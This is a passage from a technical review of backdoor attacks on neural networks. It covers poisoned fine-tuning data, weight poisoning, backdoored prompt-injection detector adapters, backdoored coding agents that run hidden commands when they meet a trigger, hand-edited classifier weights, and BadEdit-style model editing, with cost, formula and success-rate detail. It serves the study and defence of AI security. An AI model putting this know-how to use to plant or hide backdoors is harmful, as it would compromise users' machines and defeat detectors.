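Using this budget gains 53 percentage points over an untested random set. Testing 1,500 random sets and keeping the best accounts for 32 of those points, and it takes the same GPU time and no new method. The learned predictor adds the other 21. The predictor also helps with larger jobs. Training it on the small runs and then doing about ten full-size runs of 40 minutes each raised average success on the full benchmark from 28% for random sets to 69%.

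Searching for the most effective examples is worthwhile only for an attacker who can place just a handful. Bowers and colleagues chose theirs at random and still got close to 100% success with 32, so an insider who can add 32 examples as easily as four has little reason to search. The search also requires the attacker to imitate the victim's fine-tuning, so they need the right base model and something close to the right clean data. Searching can still help if the attacker guesses the wrong model. Sets selected on LLaMA-3-8B beat the best of ten random sets on six of nine other models for refusal and compliance, though on only four of nine for the destructive command.

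Very small poison sets may also be fragile. When Muhamed and colleagues doubled the clean data without changing the selected poison, the success rate fell to 0% under their standard procedure, which uses the whole dataset for every weight update. Under the more usual procedure, which updates on small batches, some runs still reached up to 71%. Souly and colleagues found that the amount of clean data hardly matters, but their datasets contained more poisoned examples, so the finding may not hold for only four.

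### Fine-tuning a copy oneself

Kurita and colleagues gave the early statement of the other attack in their 2020 paper, *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*. At the time, people typically downloaded a general language model such as BERT and fine-tuned it for a task of their own, such as telling positive reviews from negative ones. The attacker's backdoor therefore had to survive a round of training that the attacker would never see. Kurita and colleagues trained the model to minimise

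L_P(θ) + λ max(0, −∇L_P(θ)ᵀ∇L_FT(θ))

where θ stands for the weights, L_P is the error on the poisoned examples, L_FT is the attacker's estimate of the error the victim will later train to reduce, and λ sets how much the second term counts. The product of the two gradients is negative when a step that helps the victim's task would undo the backdoor. The extra term steers training towards weights where the two don't conflict.

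The attack also overwrites the numbers that represent the trigger words inside the model with the average of the numbers for words typical of the answer the attacker wants. This step edits the weights directly, which helps explain why later papers disagree about what to call the attack.

Many people now run a downloaded chat model without fine-tuning it, so an attacker often doesn't need to plan for the victim's fine-tuning. The work has also become cheap. In July 2026 the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear backdoored an open-weight model in about an hour for under $100, reportedly with ten poisoned examples. The price and time matter here, but the number of examples doesn't, because an attacker who owns the dataset could use a thousand without any victim seeing them. A low count helps an attacker who has to hide poison in someone else's data.

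*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) measured the same attack on adapters that turn a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters into a prompt-injection detector, which a developer might download to protect an application. Lelle took a public dataset of 546 training examples, added injections that carried a trigger and the label "benign", and trained for 200 steps. With 15 poisoned examples, an average of 31% of triggered injections were classified as benign. That average rose to 73% with 20 examples, 94% with 24 and 100% with 25. Clean accuracy with 25 was 95.7%, the same as for an adapter trained without poison. Everything ran on one Nvidia DGX Spark, a desktop computer.

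The results depend on the set-up. With 22 examples, they varied widely between runs, which Lelle attributes to which injections were in the sample, much as Muhamed and colleagues would predict. A smaller adapter reached only 53% with 25 examples. A trigger built from common English words reached 79%. In a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, five poisoned examples gave 58% and 15 were enough for the full effect, so Paxton-Fear's reported figure of ten is not surprising.

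The adapters also responded to phrases other than the exact trigger. Lelle's trigger cited a section of one particular RFC, one of the numbered documents that define internet standards. The adapter trained on 25 poisoned examples let through 92% of injections that cited other RFCs, but only 20% of those that cited other bodies' standards in the same format. This flexibility may be useful to an attacker, but an ordinary user could also set off the backdoor by accident, or a tester could find it without knowing the exact phrase.

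### Backdoors in coding agents

A model that labels messages only has to output one word, such as "benign", but a coding agent reads files, plans and runs commands over many steps, so a useful backdoor has to activate at the right moment without disrupting the rest of the task. In November 2026, Microsoft's security researchers discussed in *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) how both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead to an attacker's code running on someone else's machine. Three of them also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a detailed study of poisoned checkpoints.

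Syros and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, small enough to run on ordinary hardware. When the trigger appeared in a file name or in a file the agent was reading, the model issued a command the attacker had chosen. Depending on the version, the command deleted the user's work, leaked what the user typed, or opened the machine to remote control. The user never had to type the trigger, so an attacker could leave it in a public code repository and wait for an agent to read it.

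The researchers created the training data by recording every step as a much larger model, with 122 billion parameters, solved about 2,400 coding tasks. They then added poisoned copies equal to 25% or 50% of that number (roughly 600 or 1,200), and matched each with a copy that had no trigger and no malicious command. Testing only on tasks like those in training would have overstated how well the backdoor worked with fewer poisoned copies. On those tasks, both amounts gave success rates of 86% to 100%. In five real software projects, the average success rate was between 33% and 63% with fewer poisoned copies, depending on the model and the command, and between 84% and 95% with more.

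These models write out their reasoning before they act, and the poisoned examples also had to include reasoning that acknowledged the trigger. When the examples showed only the trigger and the command, success in the real projects fell to 1% for the smaller model and 0% for the larger. This requirement makes the backdoor easier to catch, because anyone who reads the agent's reasoning at the right moment will see the trigger mentioned. Syros and colleagues think a different training schedule might hide it, but they didn't test one.

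The poisoned fine-tuning also made the models worse at coding. To repair the damage, the researchers used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behavior that passes an automatic check. Each update used 64 attempts, so the smaller model's 12 updates took 768 attempts and the larger model's 22 took 1,408. The table shows average scores on two coding benchmarks, one of terminal tasks and one of real bug reports from GitHub.

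| Model | Stage | Terminal tasks | GitHub issues | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | Original | 31.0% | 42.9% | – |
| | After poisoning | 24.1% | 38.1% | 94.8% |
| | After repair | 35.6% | 40.9% | 96.2% |
| 9 billion parameters | Original | 40.9% | 54.3% | – |
| | After poisoning | 35.8% | 47.4% | 84.1% |
| | After repair | 36.5% | 47.3% | 83.8% |

Syros and colleagues write that the repair recovers most or all of the lost performance. That is fair for the smaller model, which ended up better than the original at terminal tasks, but the larger model's scores barely moved. If one excludes the tasks on which it ran out of time, the larger model comes close to the original on the GitHub issues (57.9% against 59.2%), but a user would still have a model that often fails to finish. The repair left the backdoor intact in both models, so extra training on clean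 coding tasks is not much of a defence.

The backdoor also depended on the software that connects the model to its tools. The two models reached 97% and 91% in Claude Code, which the researchers had used to prepare the training data. They reached 74% and 77% in Pi, which presents its tools in a similar way, and 37% and 63% in OpenAI's Codex, which expects commands in a different form. An attacker who publishes a model can't choose which of these programs a victim will use.

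### What editing can still save

Editing a downloaded copy of a model takes the same access as fine-tuning it, so any advantage of editing must lie elsewhere, and in the simpler cases it doesn't save much money. BadEdit's fine-tuning baseline took 2.2 hours on one GPU. At $1 to $2 per GPU-hour, the price implied by Muhamed and colleagues' estimate, that run would cost less than $5, so even an instant edit could save no more than that. The saving would add up for an attacker who wanted to alter thousands of models.

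The gap is wider for large models because training a model takes more memory than running it. In a common set-up, training every weight takes about 16 bytes per weight for the weights, gradients and optimiser's records, compared with 2 bytes to run the model. For 8 billion weights, that means 128 gigabytes instead of 16. Training only an adapter avoids most of the difference because the main weights stay fixed. Syros and colleagues did their poisoning this way on a single Nvidia A100, even for the larger model. Muhamed and colleagues needed no hardware of their own for the model because they used a commercial service to fine-tune Kimi-K2.5, an open model with a trillion parameters, 200 times. With only two poisoned examples among 200 clean ones, the best set they found gave 72% success. An attacker who wanted to distribute the result would still have to get the trained weights back from the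 service.

It is less clear whether larger models need fewer poisoned examples. Lelle's larger models did, but GPT-3.5-turbo needed more than the much smaller Llama model to learn to answer harmful questions, perhaps because of how OpenAI's service trains it. In *Kerkoporta*, the larger model was no more reliably vulnerable than the smaller one. The number of examples needed hardly matters to an attacker who controls the dataset.

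Side effects are a more serious drawback, though fine-tuning seems to cause much of the damage with or without poison. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 examples and tested it on easy science questions. The original model got 95% right, while the model fine-tuned with 100 poisoned examples got 75% and the one fine-tuned without poison got only 50%. They suspect that better-chosen harmless examples would have prevented the loss. Syros and colleagues likewise cite earlier work in which clean fine-tuning lowered small coding models' scores by about five points. An edit that changes few weights might avoid this damage, and a coding agent would then not need the repair, which took four A100s for the smaller model and four newer B200s for the larger.

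The skill these attacks require varies even more than their cost. Lelle's attack used a public dataset and a standard training library, so anyone who can fine-tune a model could carry it out. Backdooring a coding agent required a large model to generate the examples, careful construction of the poisoned ones, and isolated test environments where the agent could attempt hundreds of tasks. Syros and colleagues conclude that such agents are harder to backdoor than chat models, but they expect this to become easier as the tools improve. If an edit could produce the same behaviour without this preparation, it would save an attacker weeks of expert work, which is worth far more than the GPU time.

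## Setting the weights of image classifiers by hand

Researchers first learned to write backdoors into trained networks by working with image classifiers, which are small enough to test one neuron at a time. Each neuron adds a fixed number, its bias, to its weighted inputs to produce one number in a layer's output. Hong and colleagues showed that an attacker can use this arithmetic to connect a trigger to a chosen answer without retraining the network.

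### A path through little-used neurons

A single neuron can work as a logic gate. For example, a neuron computes "and" if it has two inputs that are each 0 or 1, both weights are 1 and the bias is −1.5. If both inputs are 1, it outputs 0.5. Otherwise the total is negative and the neuron replaces it with 0. Other settings give "or" and "not", and in principle an attacker could combine such neurons into any rule, including "if the trigger is present, raise the score for this class".

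The attacker has to fit this rule into a network whose neurons are already used to recognise images. Hong and colleagues use the many neurons in a trained network that hardly affect its answers. They switch off each neuron in turn and keep it as a candidate if accuracy on a small set of clean images doesn't drop. Then they run the same images with and without the trigger and pick the candidates whose outputs differ most, usually 3–10% of the neurons in each layer. They increase the weights feeding these neurons until their outputs for clean and triggered images barely overlap, and lower the biases so that the outputs for clean images are close to zero. Finally, they strengthen the connections from these neurons to the target class.

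About 100 images are enough because they are used only to estimate how each neuron normally behaves, not to train the network. An average over 100 images is accurate enough for that. The images don't have to come from the training set, since similar pictures from the internet work.

Most image classifiers begin with convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. The researchers replaced one to three filters in the first layer with copies of the trigger pattern, so that those filters respond strongly wherever the pattern appears. They found that altering any one of about 90% of a network's filters reduced accuracy by less than 5%. For the more complex networks, they also used gradients to adjust the trigger so that it strongly activated the neurons they planned to edit. This makes the edit easier, but the attacker can no longer choose the trigger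 freely.

### Accuracy, time and effort

Hong and colleagues tested the attack on images of handwritten digits, house numbers, everyday objects (in small pictures), and the faces of public figures. In every result they report, the attack success rate was at least 96% and clean accuracy fell by about three percentage points or less. The table compares some of these results with those of the models they trained on poisoned data, giving clean accuracy first and attack success rate second.

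| Images and network | Original accuracy | Poisoned training | Edited weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, simple layered network | 97% | 97% / 100% | 95% / 100% |
| House numbers, simple layered network | 81% | 74% / 93% | 81% / 96% |
| House numbers, convolutional network | 89% | 89% / 98% | 86% / 99% |
| Objects, ResNet18 | 92% | 94% / 100% | 92% / 100% |
| Faces, Inception-ResNet | 98% | 98% / 97% | 99% / 99% |

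The two methods worked about equally well. The paper gives results for only 13 of the 24 possible combinations of network, dataset and trigger. It omits combinations where the trigger didn't suit the images or neither method succeeded, so 96% is the minimum among the attacks that worked.

Editing took a few minutes for the simpler networks and an hour for the face classifier on a laptop with a four-core processor. Hong and colleagues say that editing takes less computation than poisoned training, even if the attacker has to repeat it several times, but they don't report how long the poisoned models took to train.

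The researchers also don't say how many hours of human work the attack took. A program makes the edits, but a person has to decide how many neurons to use in each layer, how far to raise the weights and where to set the biases. After inserting each filter, the researchers checked whether a defender's pruning (removing the network's least active parts) would delete it, and chose another if so. They needed fewer than ten attempts per model to get past existing defences.

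The result may depend on who makes these choices. In *Data Free Backdoor Attacks* (2024), Cao, Jia and colleagues repeated the attack on a digit classifier with 10,000 images and got a success rate of 94.6%. Hong and colleagues had reported 100% on the same kind of network with no more than 250 images. The later rate was lower despite using at least 40 times as many images, possibly because the two teams used different triggers or settings.

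The two papers also differ on how well the backdoor survives further training. Hong and colleagues set the biases so that clean images produce almost no gradient in the edited weights, which should stop further training from changing them. In their tests, five more passes over clean data lowered the backdoor's success rate by about 11%, compared with up to 16% for poisoned models. Cao and colleagues trained for up to 50 passes and found that the success rate kept falling.

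### Small changes to every weight

Garg, Goel and Kumar (2020), in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, had earlier tried changing nearly every weight by a tiny amount. They hoped to hide the backdoor among the rounding differences that appear when someone moves a model to other hardware or compresses it. They start with a trained network and its full training set, and add a copy of every example with the trigger inserted and the attacker's label. They then train the network on both sets to keep its original answers on clean examples and give the attacker's answer on triggered ones. After each update, they move any weight that is more than ε from its original value back within that limit.

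The table shows how the limit affected networks of 20, 32 and 56 layers that classify pictures of objects. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate.

| Layers | Original accuracy | ε = 0.002 | ε = 0.005 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 91.5% | 86.8% / 18.1% | 87.3% / 90.6% | 90.2% / 100.0% |
| 32 | 92.3% | 88.3% / 36.8% | 90.4% / 99.4% | 91.8% / 100.0% |
| 56 | 93.3% | 89.3% / 75.4% | 92.0% / 99.9% | 92.9% / 100.0% |

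Deeper networks needed smaller changes. But the tightest limit on the size of the changes gave the weakest backdoor and reduced clean accuracy the most.

It doesn't save computation either. The attacker fine-tunes the model while limiting how far the weights can move. This requires all the training data, and because the method doubles the dataset, each pass takes about twice as long. Hong and colleagues point out that random noise in the weights can erase a backdoor made with such small changes, whereas their own larger edits kept a success rate of at least 98% when they added enough noise to cut accuracy by 5%.

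Other researchers have replaced part of a network with a malicious subnetwork or flipped individual bits in memory. Several groups have looked for ways to backdoor a model without its training data, which owners often keep private.

### What "data-free" leaves out

In *A Data-free Backdoor Injection Approach in Neural Networks*, Lv, Yue and colleagues (2023) use "data-free" to mean without access to the original training or test data, as in research on transferring knowledge between models. Their attack still uses plenty of other data. For example, they used photographs of celebrities to backdoor a classifier of everyday objects. They added the trigger to some photographs and fine-tuned the network to give the target answer for those, while keeping its scores on the rest close to the original model's. This works because the network can learn to link the trigger to the target whatever else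 is in the picture.

On the classification tasks, success rates ranged from 94% to 100% and clean accuracy fell by no more than two percentage points. Fine-tuning took between 55 seconds and about two hours on a consumer graphics card. The longest run was for GPT-2, an early language model set up to sort film reviews into positive and negative. It would have taken 74 hours if redundant examples hadn't first been removed from the substitute data.

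*DBIA* (Lv, Ma and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, also used a poisoned substitute dataset. Its attack targeted vision transformers, image models built on the same architecture as modern language models. When the later team ran both attacks on one vision transformer, DBIA reached a 79% success rate in 30 minutes, and the newer method reached 100% in less than four minutes.

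*A Practical Trigger-Free Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a "data-free" attack, meaning that the attacker has neither the training data nor anything similar to it, but does have pictures of whatever the network should misclassify. In the paper's example, the attacker fine-tunes a face-recognition model on photographs of Alice so that it identifies her as Candy, whom the door system lets in. The attacker adds no pattern to the images, so Alice's face is in effect the trigger. The attack took between 85 and 137 seconds on one graphics card. The researchers expected lower success rates than with an ordinary trigger, and considered the attack complete if its success rate was comparable to the network's normal accuracy, which ranged from 63% to 99% across their three datasets.

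Cao and colleagues use no data or training. They choose one neuron in each layer except the last and turn these into a path to the target class. The first neuron responds only to the small patch where the trigger will go. They calculate the trigger pattern that gives this neuron the highest possible weighted sum by making each pixel as bright as possible where its weight is positive and as dark as possible where it is negative.

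Suppose the patch has four pixels with values between 0 and 1, and the neuron's weights for them are 1, −1, 1 and −1. The trigger is then 1, 0, 1, 0, which gives a weighted sum of 2. With a bias of −1.9, the neuron outputs 0.1 for the exact trigger and 0 for any patch that differs from it by a total of 0.1 or more. Later neurons on the path amplify this output. In a four-layer network, multiplying by 10 three times turns 0.1 into 100, which is added to the target class's score and subtracted from every other class's.

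The attack succeeded on every triggered image in ten pairings of network and dataset. Only one of about 185,000 tests with clean images activated the path. Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on the smaller datasets and by up to 2.7 points on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Cao and colleagues suspect that choosing neurons at random does more harm on such a complex task. An attacker with no images can't check for this damage before releasing the model. The edit also sets many weights to exactly zero and creates a path that clean data almost never activates, and a defender could look for both signs.

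Apart from access to the weights, the attacks' requirements differ as follows.

| Attack | What the attacker does without | What the attacker still needs | Method | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Nothing | The full training set | Fine-tuning with a limit | – |
| Hong and colleagues | The training set | 50–250 similar images | Measuring and adjusting | Minutes to an hour on a laptop |
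| Lv and colleagues, 2023 | Data from the model's own task | Unrelated data of the same type | Fine-tuning | 1 minute to 2 hours on one GPU |
| Wang and colleagues, trigger-free | The training data or anything like it | Pictures of what the model should misclassify | Fine-tuning | About 1.5 to 2.5 minutes on one GPU |
| Cao and colleagues | All data | The range of valid pixel values | Calculation | Under a second without a GPU |

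Editing the weights by hand again saves little money. Lv and colleagues' fine-tuning of a ResNet18, the kind of network that Cao and colleagues edited in less than a second, would cost about 19 cents at $2 per GPU-hour. The attacker gains more from not having to collect data or get a training run to work. Editing by hand also takes less skill than it used to. Hong and colleagues' method requires judgement at each layer, while Cao and colleagues' method has few settings besides the size of the first signal, the amplification and the size of the trigger, and it works over a range of values for each.

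### How small an edit can be

Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, derived an exact formula for the smallest change to one layer's weights that produces a given change in a network's output. They measure the size of an edit by squaring the change in each weight, adding up the squares and taking the square root. If a single input reaches the layer as the list of numbers z, and the layer's output has to change by d, the smallest edit is

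ΔW = d zᵀ / ‖z‖²

and its size is ‖d‖ / ‖z‖, where ‖z‖ is the length of z. If the layer isn't the last one, d is the change needed at that point in the network, which one finds by working backwards from the desired output. The derivation requires that the later layers can be reversed, at least for outputs near the current one.

In a small example, the final layer has two inputs and two classes, "stop" and "speed limit". The weights for "stop" are (2, 1) and those for "speed limit" are (1, 1). An image that reaches the layer as z = (3, 4) scores 2×3 + 1×4 = 10 for "stop" and 7 for "speed limit". The smallest edit that removes this lead of 3 lowers the first score by 1.5 and raises the second by 1.5. Since ‖z‖² is 25, the formula changes the "stop" weights by −1.5 × (3, 4) / 25, or (−0.18, −0.24), and the "speed limit" weights by (0.18, 0.24). Both scores are now 8.5, and a slightly larger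 edit in the same direction changes the answer to "speed limit". The size of the edit is 0.42, compared with 2.65 for the original weights.

A backdoor must also not affect clean images. Suppose a clean image reaches the layer as (4, 3) and scores 11 for "stop" and 7 for "speed limit". The edit would cut the lead of "stop" from 4 to about 1.1. To leave both scores unchanged, the attacker can use only the part of (3, 4) that is perpendicular to (4, 3). That part has length 1.4 instead of 5, so the smallest edit is about 3.6 times as large, at 1.52. If the two images' vectors had been perpendicular, an edit of size 0.42 would have been enough.

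The size of the smallest possible edit therefore depends on how confident the network is and on how similar its internal activations are for triggered and clean inputs. This helps explain why Hong and colleagues look for neurons that respond differently to triggered and clean inputs, and why unusual trigger patterns worked better for them. It also suggests that edits to wide layers can be very hard to see. If the same lead of 3 came from a layer with 4,096 inputs, all equal to 1, each weight would change by less than 0.0004 under the formula. The edit would change all 8,192 weights for the two classes, though, so the smallest edit in total size is not the one that changes the fewest weights.

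Evans and Tanner checked the formula on a five-layer network by training one layer at a time to change the answer for a single input while keeping the edit small. No successful edit was smaller than the minimum the formula predicted. In the fourth layer, the predicted minimum was 0.104, and training found an edit of 0.110.

They also derived a more general lower limit that applies to changes in several layers at once. By their calculation, the limit for one image in a ResNet18 was about 0.003. When they removed small weights from the network, the answer changed only once the total change had reached 0.09, nearly 30 times the limit. The two results are consistent because removing small weights isn't an attempt to find the smallest effective edit, but a defender could not use the limit to predict when a model will fail.

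Neither result shows how much work it takes to find a useful edit. The formula applies to inputs that the attacker specifies, but a backdoor has to work on triggered inputs that nobody has tried. If there are many clean inputs to protect, an exact solution may not exist, and the formula then gives the closest compromise.

### From small classifiers to language models

Hong and colleagues' digit classifier has about 25,000 weights and 32 neurons between its input and output layers. Testing each neuron on 100 images takes 3,200 forward passes. Llama-3-8B has 8 billion weights, more than 300,000 times as many as the classifier. It has about 459,000 neurons in the comparable parts of its layers, so the same test would take about 46 million passes. An attacker would need a quicker way to choose which neurons to change.

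Image classifiers and language models also differ in their triggers and outputs. Cao and colleagues can calculate an ideal trigger because a pixel can take any value in its range, but a text trigger has to consist of tokens in the model's vocabulary. An attacker with write access could change the numbers that represent those tokens, as Kurita and colleagues did, though this requires another edit. The attacker only has to raise one score high enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer, but may have to make a language model write a whole command, one token at a time.

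Cao and colleagues' method also depends on neurons that output exactly zero for clean inputs. Many language models use smoother activation functions that seldom give exactly zero. They also rescale the signal between layers, which would interfere with a carefully set amplification. Cao and colleagues leave transformers and language tasks to future work.

Lv and colleagues backdoored GPT-2 with a 100% success rate, but they used fine-tuning, and the model only had to choose between two labels. Evans and Tanner give some evidence from Phi-2, a small language model that answers questions by writing text. They used poisoned training to create backdoors that are meant to stay inactive until someone compresses the model. In one image classifier, compression raised the attack success rate from 10% to 96% and hardly affected clean accuracy. In Phi-2, the backdoor already worked 45.5% of the time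 before compression and 86% afterwards, while clean accuracy fell from 84% to 77.5%.

The formula for the smallest edit doesn't strictly apply to Phi-2 either, because its later layers can't be reversed. Evans and Tanner replaced those layers with a linear approximation that is accurate only for small changes, and they treat the result as a guide to which layers are sensitive rather than a guarantee. They estimated that later layers need smaller edits than earlier ones. BadEdit is also based on this kind of least-squares calculation, which it applies to a few chosen layers of a language model, so it doesn't need to test every neuron.

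## BadEdit and backdoors by model editing

BadEdit adapts a technique for correcting facts in language models. Retraining a model to fix one wrong answer takes a lot of compute, so researchers looked for ways to rewrite a single stored fact. Kevin Meng and colleagues published two of the best-known methods, ROME in 2022 and MEMIT soon afterwards. Both treat part of the network as a memory and replace an entry in it. In BadEdit, Li and colleagues used the same approach to make a model associate a trigger with the attacker's answer.

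### Feed-forward layers as a memory

Each layer of a language model receives a list of numbers for every token and has two main parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's numbers by a weight matrix and applies a simple function to get an intermediate list, k. It then multiplies k by a second matrix, W, and adds the result, v = Wk, to the token's numbers.

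Model-editing researchers call k a key and v a value. In a sentence that begins "The CEO of Apple is", the key represents the phrase "CEO of Apple", and the value pushes the model towards "Tim Cook". To make the model give another name, an editor changes W so that this key produces a different value. Every key passes through W, so a change meant for one answer can alter others.

Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *DualEdit*, set out the calculation that keeps this disturbance small. Let k\* be the key to change and v\* the value it should produce. The columns of K₀ are a sample of the layer's other keys, and V₀ holds their present values. The new matrix Ŵ should minimise

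‖ŴK₀ − V₀‖, subject to Ŵk\* = v\*

The chosen key must produce exactly the new value, while the other keys should produce values as close as possible to their old ones, as measured by the sum of squared differences. The solution is

Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

where C = K₀K₀ᵀ records how strongly the other keys use each neuron and which neurons they use together. Without C, this is the same as Evans and Tanner's formula for the smallest edit to a layer. Including C gives the edit that disturbs the other keys least.

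Suppose only two neurons feed W. Across the sampled keys, the first neuron's squared outputs add up to 100 and the second's to 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The new key is (1, 1). The smallest edit would divide the correction equally between the two neurons' weights, so an ordinary key of (1, 0) would receive half of the correction meant for the new key. The formula with C puts 99% of the correction on the second neuron's weights, because that neuron's outputs are small across the sampled keys, so the key (1, 0) receives only 1%.

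### From one fact to a backdoor

A fact has a fairly stable key, but a trigger has to work in any sentence, and its key varies with the words before it. Li and colleagues therefore use several keys for one backdoor. They start with 15 ordinary examples of the task and make a copy of each with the trigger inserted at a random position. They run the model on the copies and record the key at the trigger's position, averaging over several different openings added to the text. Next they look for a value that makes the model give the attacker's answer. This takes 40 gradient steps, but the steps adjust only the value and leave the weights alone. The change to the weights then comes from a formula:

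Δ = R K_bᵀ(C + K_bK_bᵀ)⁻¹

K_b holds the triggered keys, and R holds the gaps between the values they produce now and the values the attacker wants. This version balances the new pairs against the old ones instead of forcing an exact match. Li and colleagues add a second term of the same form for clean examples with correct answers, to protect the model's normal performance on the task. They spread the edit over three neighbouring layers and apply it in five small batches, because one large batch worked less well. The full edit changes about 2% of the weights in GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and about 3% in GPT-J (6 billion).

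BadEdit needs few examples because the attacker supplies information that fine-tuning has to extract from the data. Fine-tuning adjusts up to 1.5 billion weights, and the model must learn from the examples that only the trigger determines the answer. In BadEdit, the attacker specifies the trigger's position, which leaves a list of 1,600 numbers to find for each example. The examples mainly show how the trigger's key varies with context. Ten were enough for a backdoor in film-review classification, while one involving facts needed about 15. Larger models seemed to need slightly more. With 5 to 11 examples, the attack succeeded considerably more often on GPT2-XL than on a Llama model with 13 billion parameters, though it worked well on both with 15.

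Rare triggers work best. When Li and colleagues applied the edit in two batches, a meaningless pair of letters worked every time on film reviews, while "love" worked 5.7% of the time and "beautiful" never did. With five batches, the two ordinary words reached 87% and 92%. Li and colleagues suspect the model has learned common words too well, in too many uses, for the edit to tie them to one answer. A similar possible reason, based on the formula, is that a common word's key resembles many others in C, so the edit can't change its value much without disturbing them.

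### Success and survival

Li and colleagues tested four backdoors. The triggered model had to label every film review "Negative", put every news article under "Sports", give "Hungarian" as anyone's mother tongue, or express a dislike of whatever topic the user asked about. They then trained the edited models further on clean data, using the task's full training set for reviews and news, and a general set of instructions and answers for the other two. The table gives the attack success rate before and after this training.

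| Backdoor | GPT2-XL, before | GPT2-XL, after | GPT-J, before | GPT-J, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89.3% |
| News topics | 99.95% | 99.9% | 100% | 85.1% |
| Mother tongue | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.97% | 99.85% |
| Opinions | 96.4% | 82.5% | 96.9% | 84.4% |

This is strong evidence that edited backdoors survive clean training, but it doesn't show that they survive it better than fine-tuned ones. Li and colleagues put fine-tuned models through the same clean training, but those models had learned their backdoors from only 15 examples, and many of the backdoors were weak to begin with. On GPT2-XL, for instance, the simplest kind of fine-tuning gave 73.7% on reviews and 30.8% on news before the clean training, and 22.2% and 3.5% after it. A backdoor trained on thousands of examples might have lasted longer.

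The edit barely changed GPT2-XL's accuracy on clean inputs. The model classified 57.8% of ordinary reviews correctly both before and after the edit, but this is a weak test because guessing would score about 50%. With a few worked examples in the prompt, it scored 86.1% both times, which is more convincing.

The backdoor depends more on the particular answer word than on its meaning. Li and colleagues kept the trigger but asked the models to answer "Bad" where the edit had used "Negative". The success rate on reviews fell to 61% for GPT2-XL and 58% for GPT-J. Rewording the rest of the prompt had less effect, and they report an average loss of under five percentage points across the four tasks. An attacker can't choose how a victim will phrase a prompt, so the near-perfect figures in the table are best cases.

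### Where the 65-fold saving comes from

The often-quoted figures for BadEdit, 15 samples and 120 seconds, come from the GPT2-XL experiments on an Nvidia A100. The next table compares BadEdit with ordinary fine-tuning on film reviews. The cost column assumes $2 per GPU-hour, the upper end of the price range implied by Muhamed and colleagues' estimate. The last column shows the relative drop in exactly correct answers on CoQA, a set of conversational questions unrelated to film reviews.

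| Model | Method | Examples | Time | Cost | Attack success rate | Drop on unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | Fine-tuning | 67,349 | 7,780 s | $4.32 | 99.3% | 29% |
| | Fine-tuning | 1,500 | 0.5 h | $1.00 | 97.4% | 26% |
| | Fine-tuning | 150 | 0.2 h | $0.40 | 89.5% | 27% |
| | Fine-tuning | 15 | 200 s | $0.11 | 73.7% | 25% |
| | BadEdit | 15 | 120 s | $0.07 | 100% | 0.4% |
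| GPT-J | Fine-tuning | 67,349 | 16,190 s | $8.99 | 99.5% | 28% |
| | BadEdit | 15 | 380 s | $0.21 | 100% | 0.2% |

On GPT2-XL, BadEdit was 65 times faster than fine-tuning on the full dataset, but only 1.7 times faster than fine-tuning on the same 15 examples it used. The rest of the gap exists because the full fine-tuning run used about 4,500 times as much data. The 15-example comparison is a little unfair to BadEdit because that fine-tuning run produced a much less reliable backdoor. The most useful comparison is probably with fine-tuning on 1,500 examples, which came close to BadEdit's success rate but took 15 times as long and cost 93 cents more.

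Even the largest saving in the table is less than $9, and collecting 1,500 labelled film reviews is easy. The number of examples needed would matter more for a task with no public dataset, where someone would have to write them.

Memory could matter more to an attacker with little equipment. Fine-tuning GPT2-XL took 60 gigabytes of graphics memory, which requires a data-centre card, while BadEdit took 10.4, which fits on many gaming cards. For GPT-J the figures were 70 and 31.6 gigabytes. Training an adapter would have narrowed this gap, but Li and colleagues didn't include this among their baselines.

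BadEdit's clearest advantage, shown in the last column, is that it preserved the model's other abilities. Fine-tuning reduced the model's correct answers on unrelated questions by at least a quarter, whatever the number of examples, while the edit barely reduced them. A user who tried the fine-tuned model on anything except film reviews might well discard it. A more careful attacker could limit the damage from fine-tuning by mixing in other kinds of text or training an adapter, so the difference may be smaller than the table shows, but BadEdit needed no such precautions.

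### Costs outside the 120 seconds

BadEdit uses more text than the 15 samples. The triggered copies bring the total to 30, or to 20 for film reviews, where Li and colleagues used only five of the clean examples. Far more text went into C, the summary of the layer's existing keys. Li and colleagues took C from files that Meng and colleagues had already computed from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text.

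An attacker whose model has no such files would have to compute them. A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token. If the samples averaged 500 tokens, processing them with GPT2-XL would take about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ operations. An A100 running at a third of its top speed would finish in about 25 minutes, or roughly ten if each pass stopped at the edited layers. By this estimate, preparing C takes several times as long as the edit itself and cancels much of the time saved compared with the 1,500-example run. It would still cost less than a dollar, and the attacker could reuse the result for any number of backdoors in the same model.

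Li and colleagues also took their choice of layers from the earlier work on facts, in which Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find the layers that matter most when a model recalls a fact. In GPT2-XL, edits at layers 15 to 35 came close to 100% success, while edits at the first ten and last five layers worked much less well. An attacker could therefore skip the tracing and find a suitable layer in a few trials at about seven cents each. The attacker would also need to test each trial, and might have to try different triggers and numbers of batches.

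### MEGen and longer answers

BadEdit mostly made models produce a wrong label or a short phrase. *MEGen* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of least-squares edit to make a chat model complete the user's task and add misleading or dangerous text to its answer. A small language model first picks a trigger word that fits naturally into the instructions. The edit then treats that word and the text just before it as one key, so the word alone is less likely to set off the backdoor.

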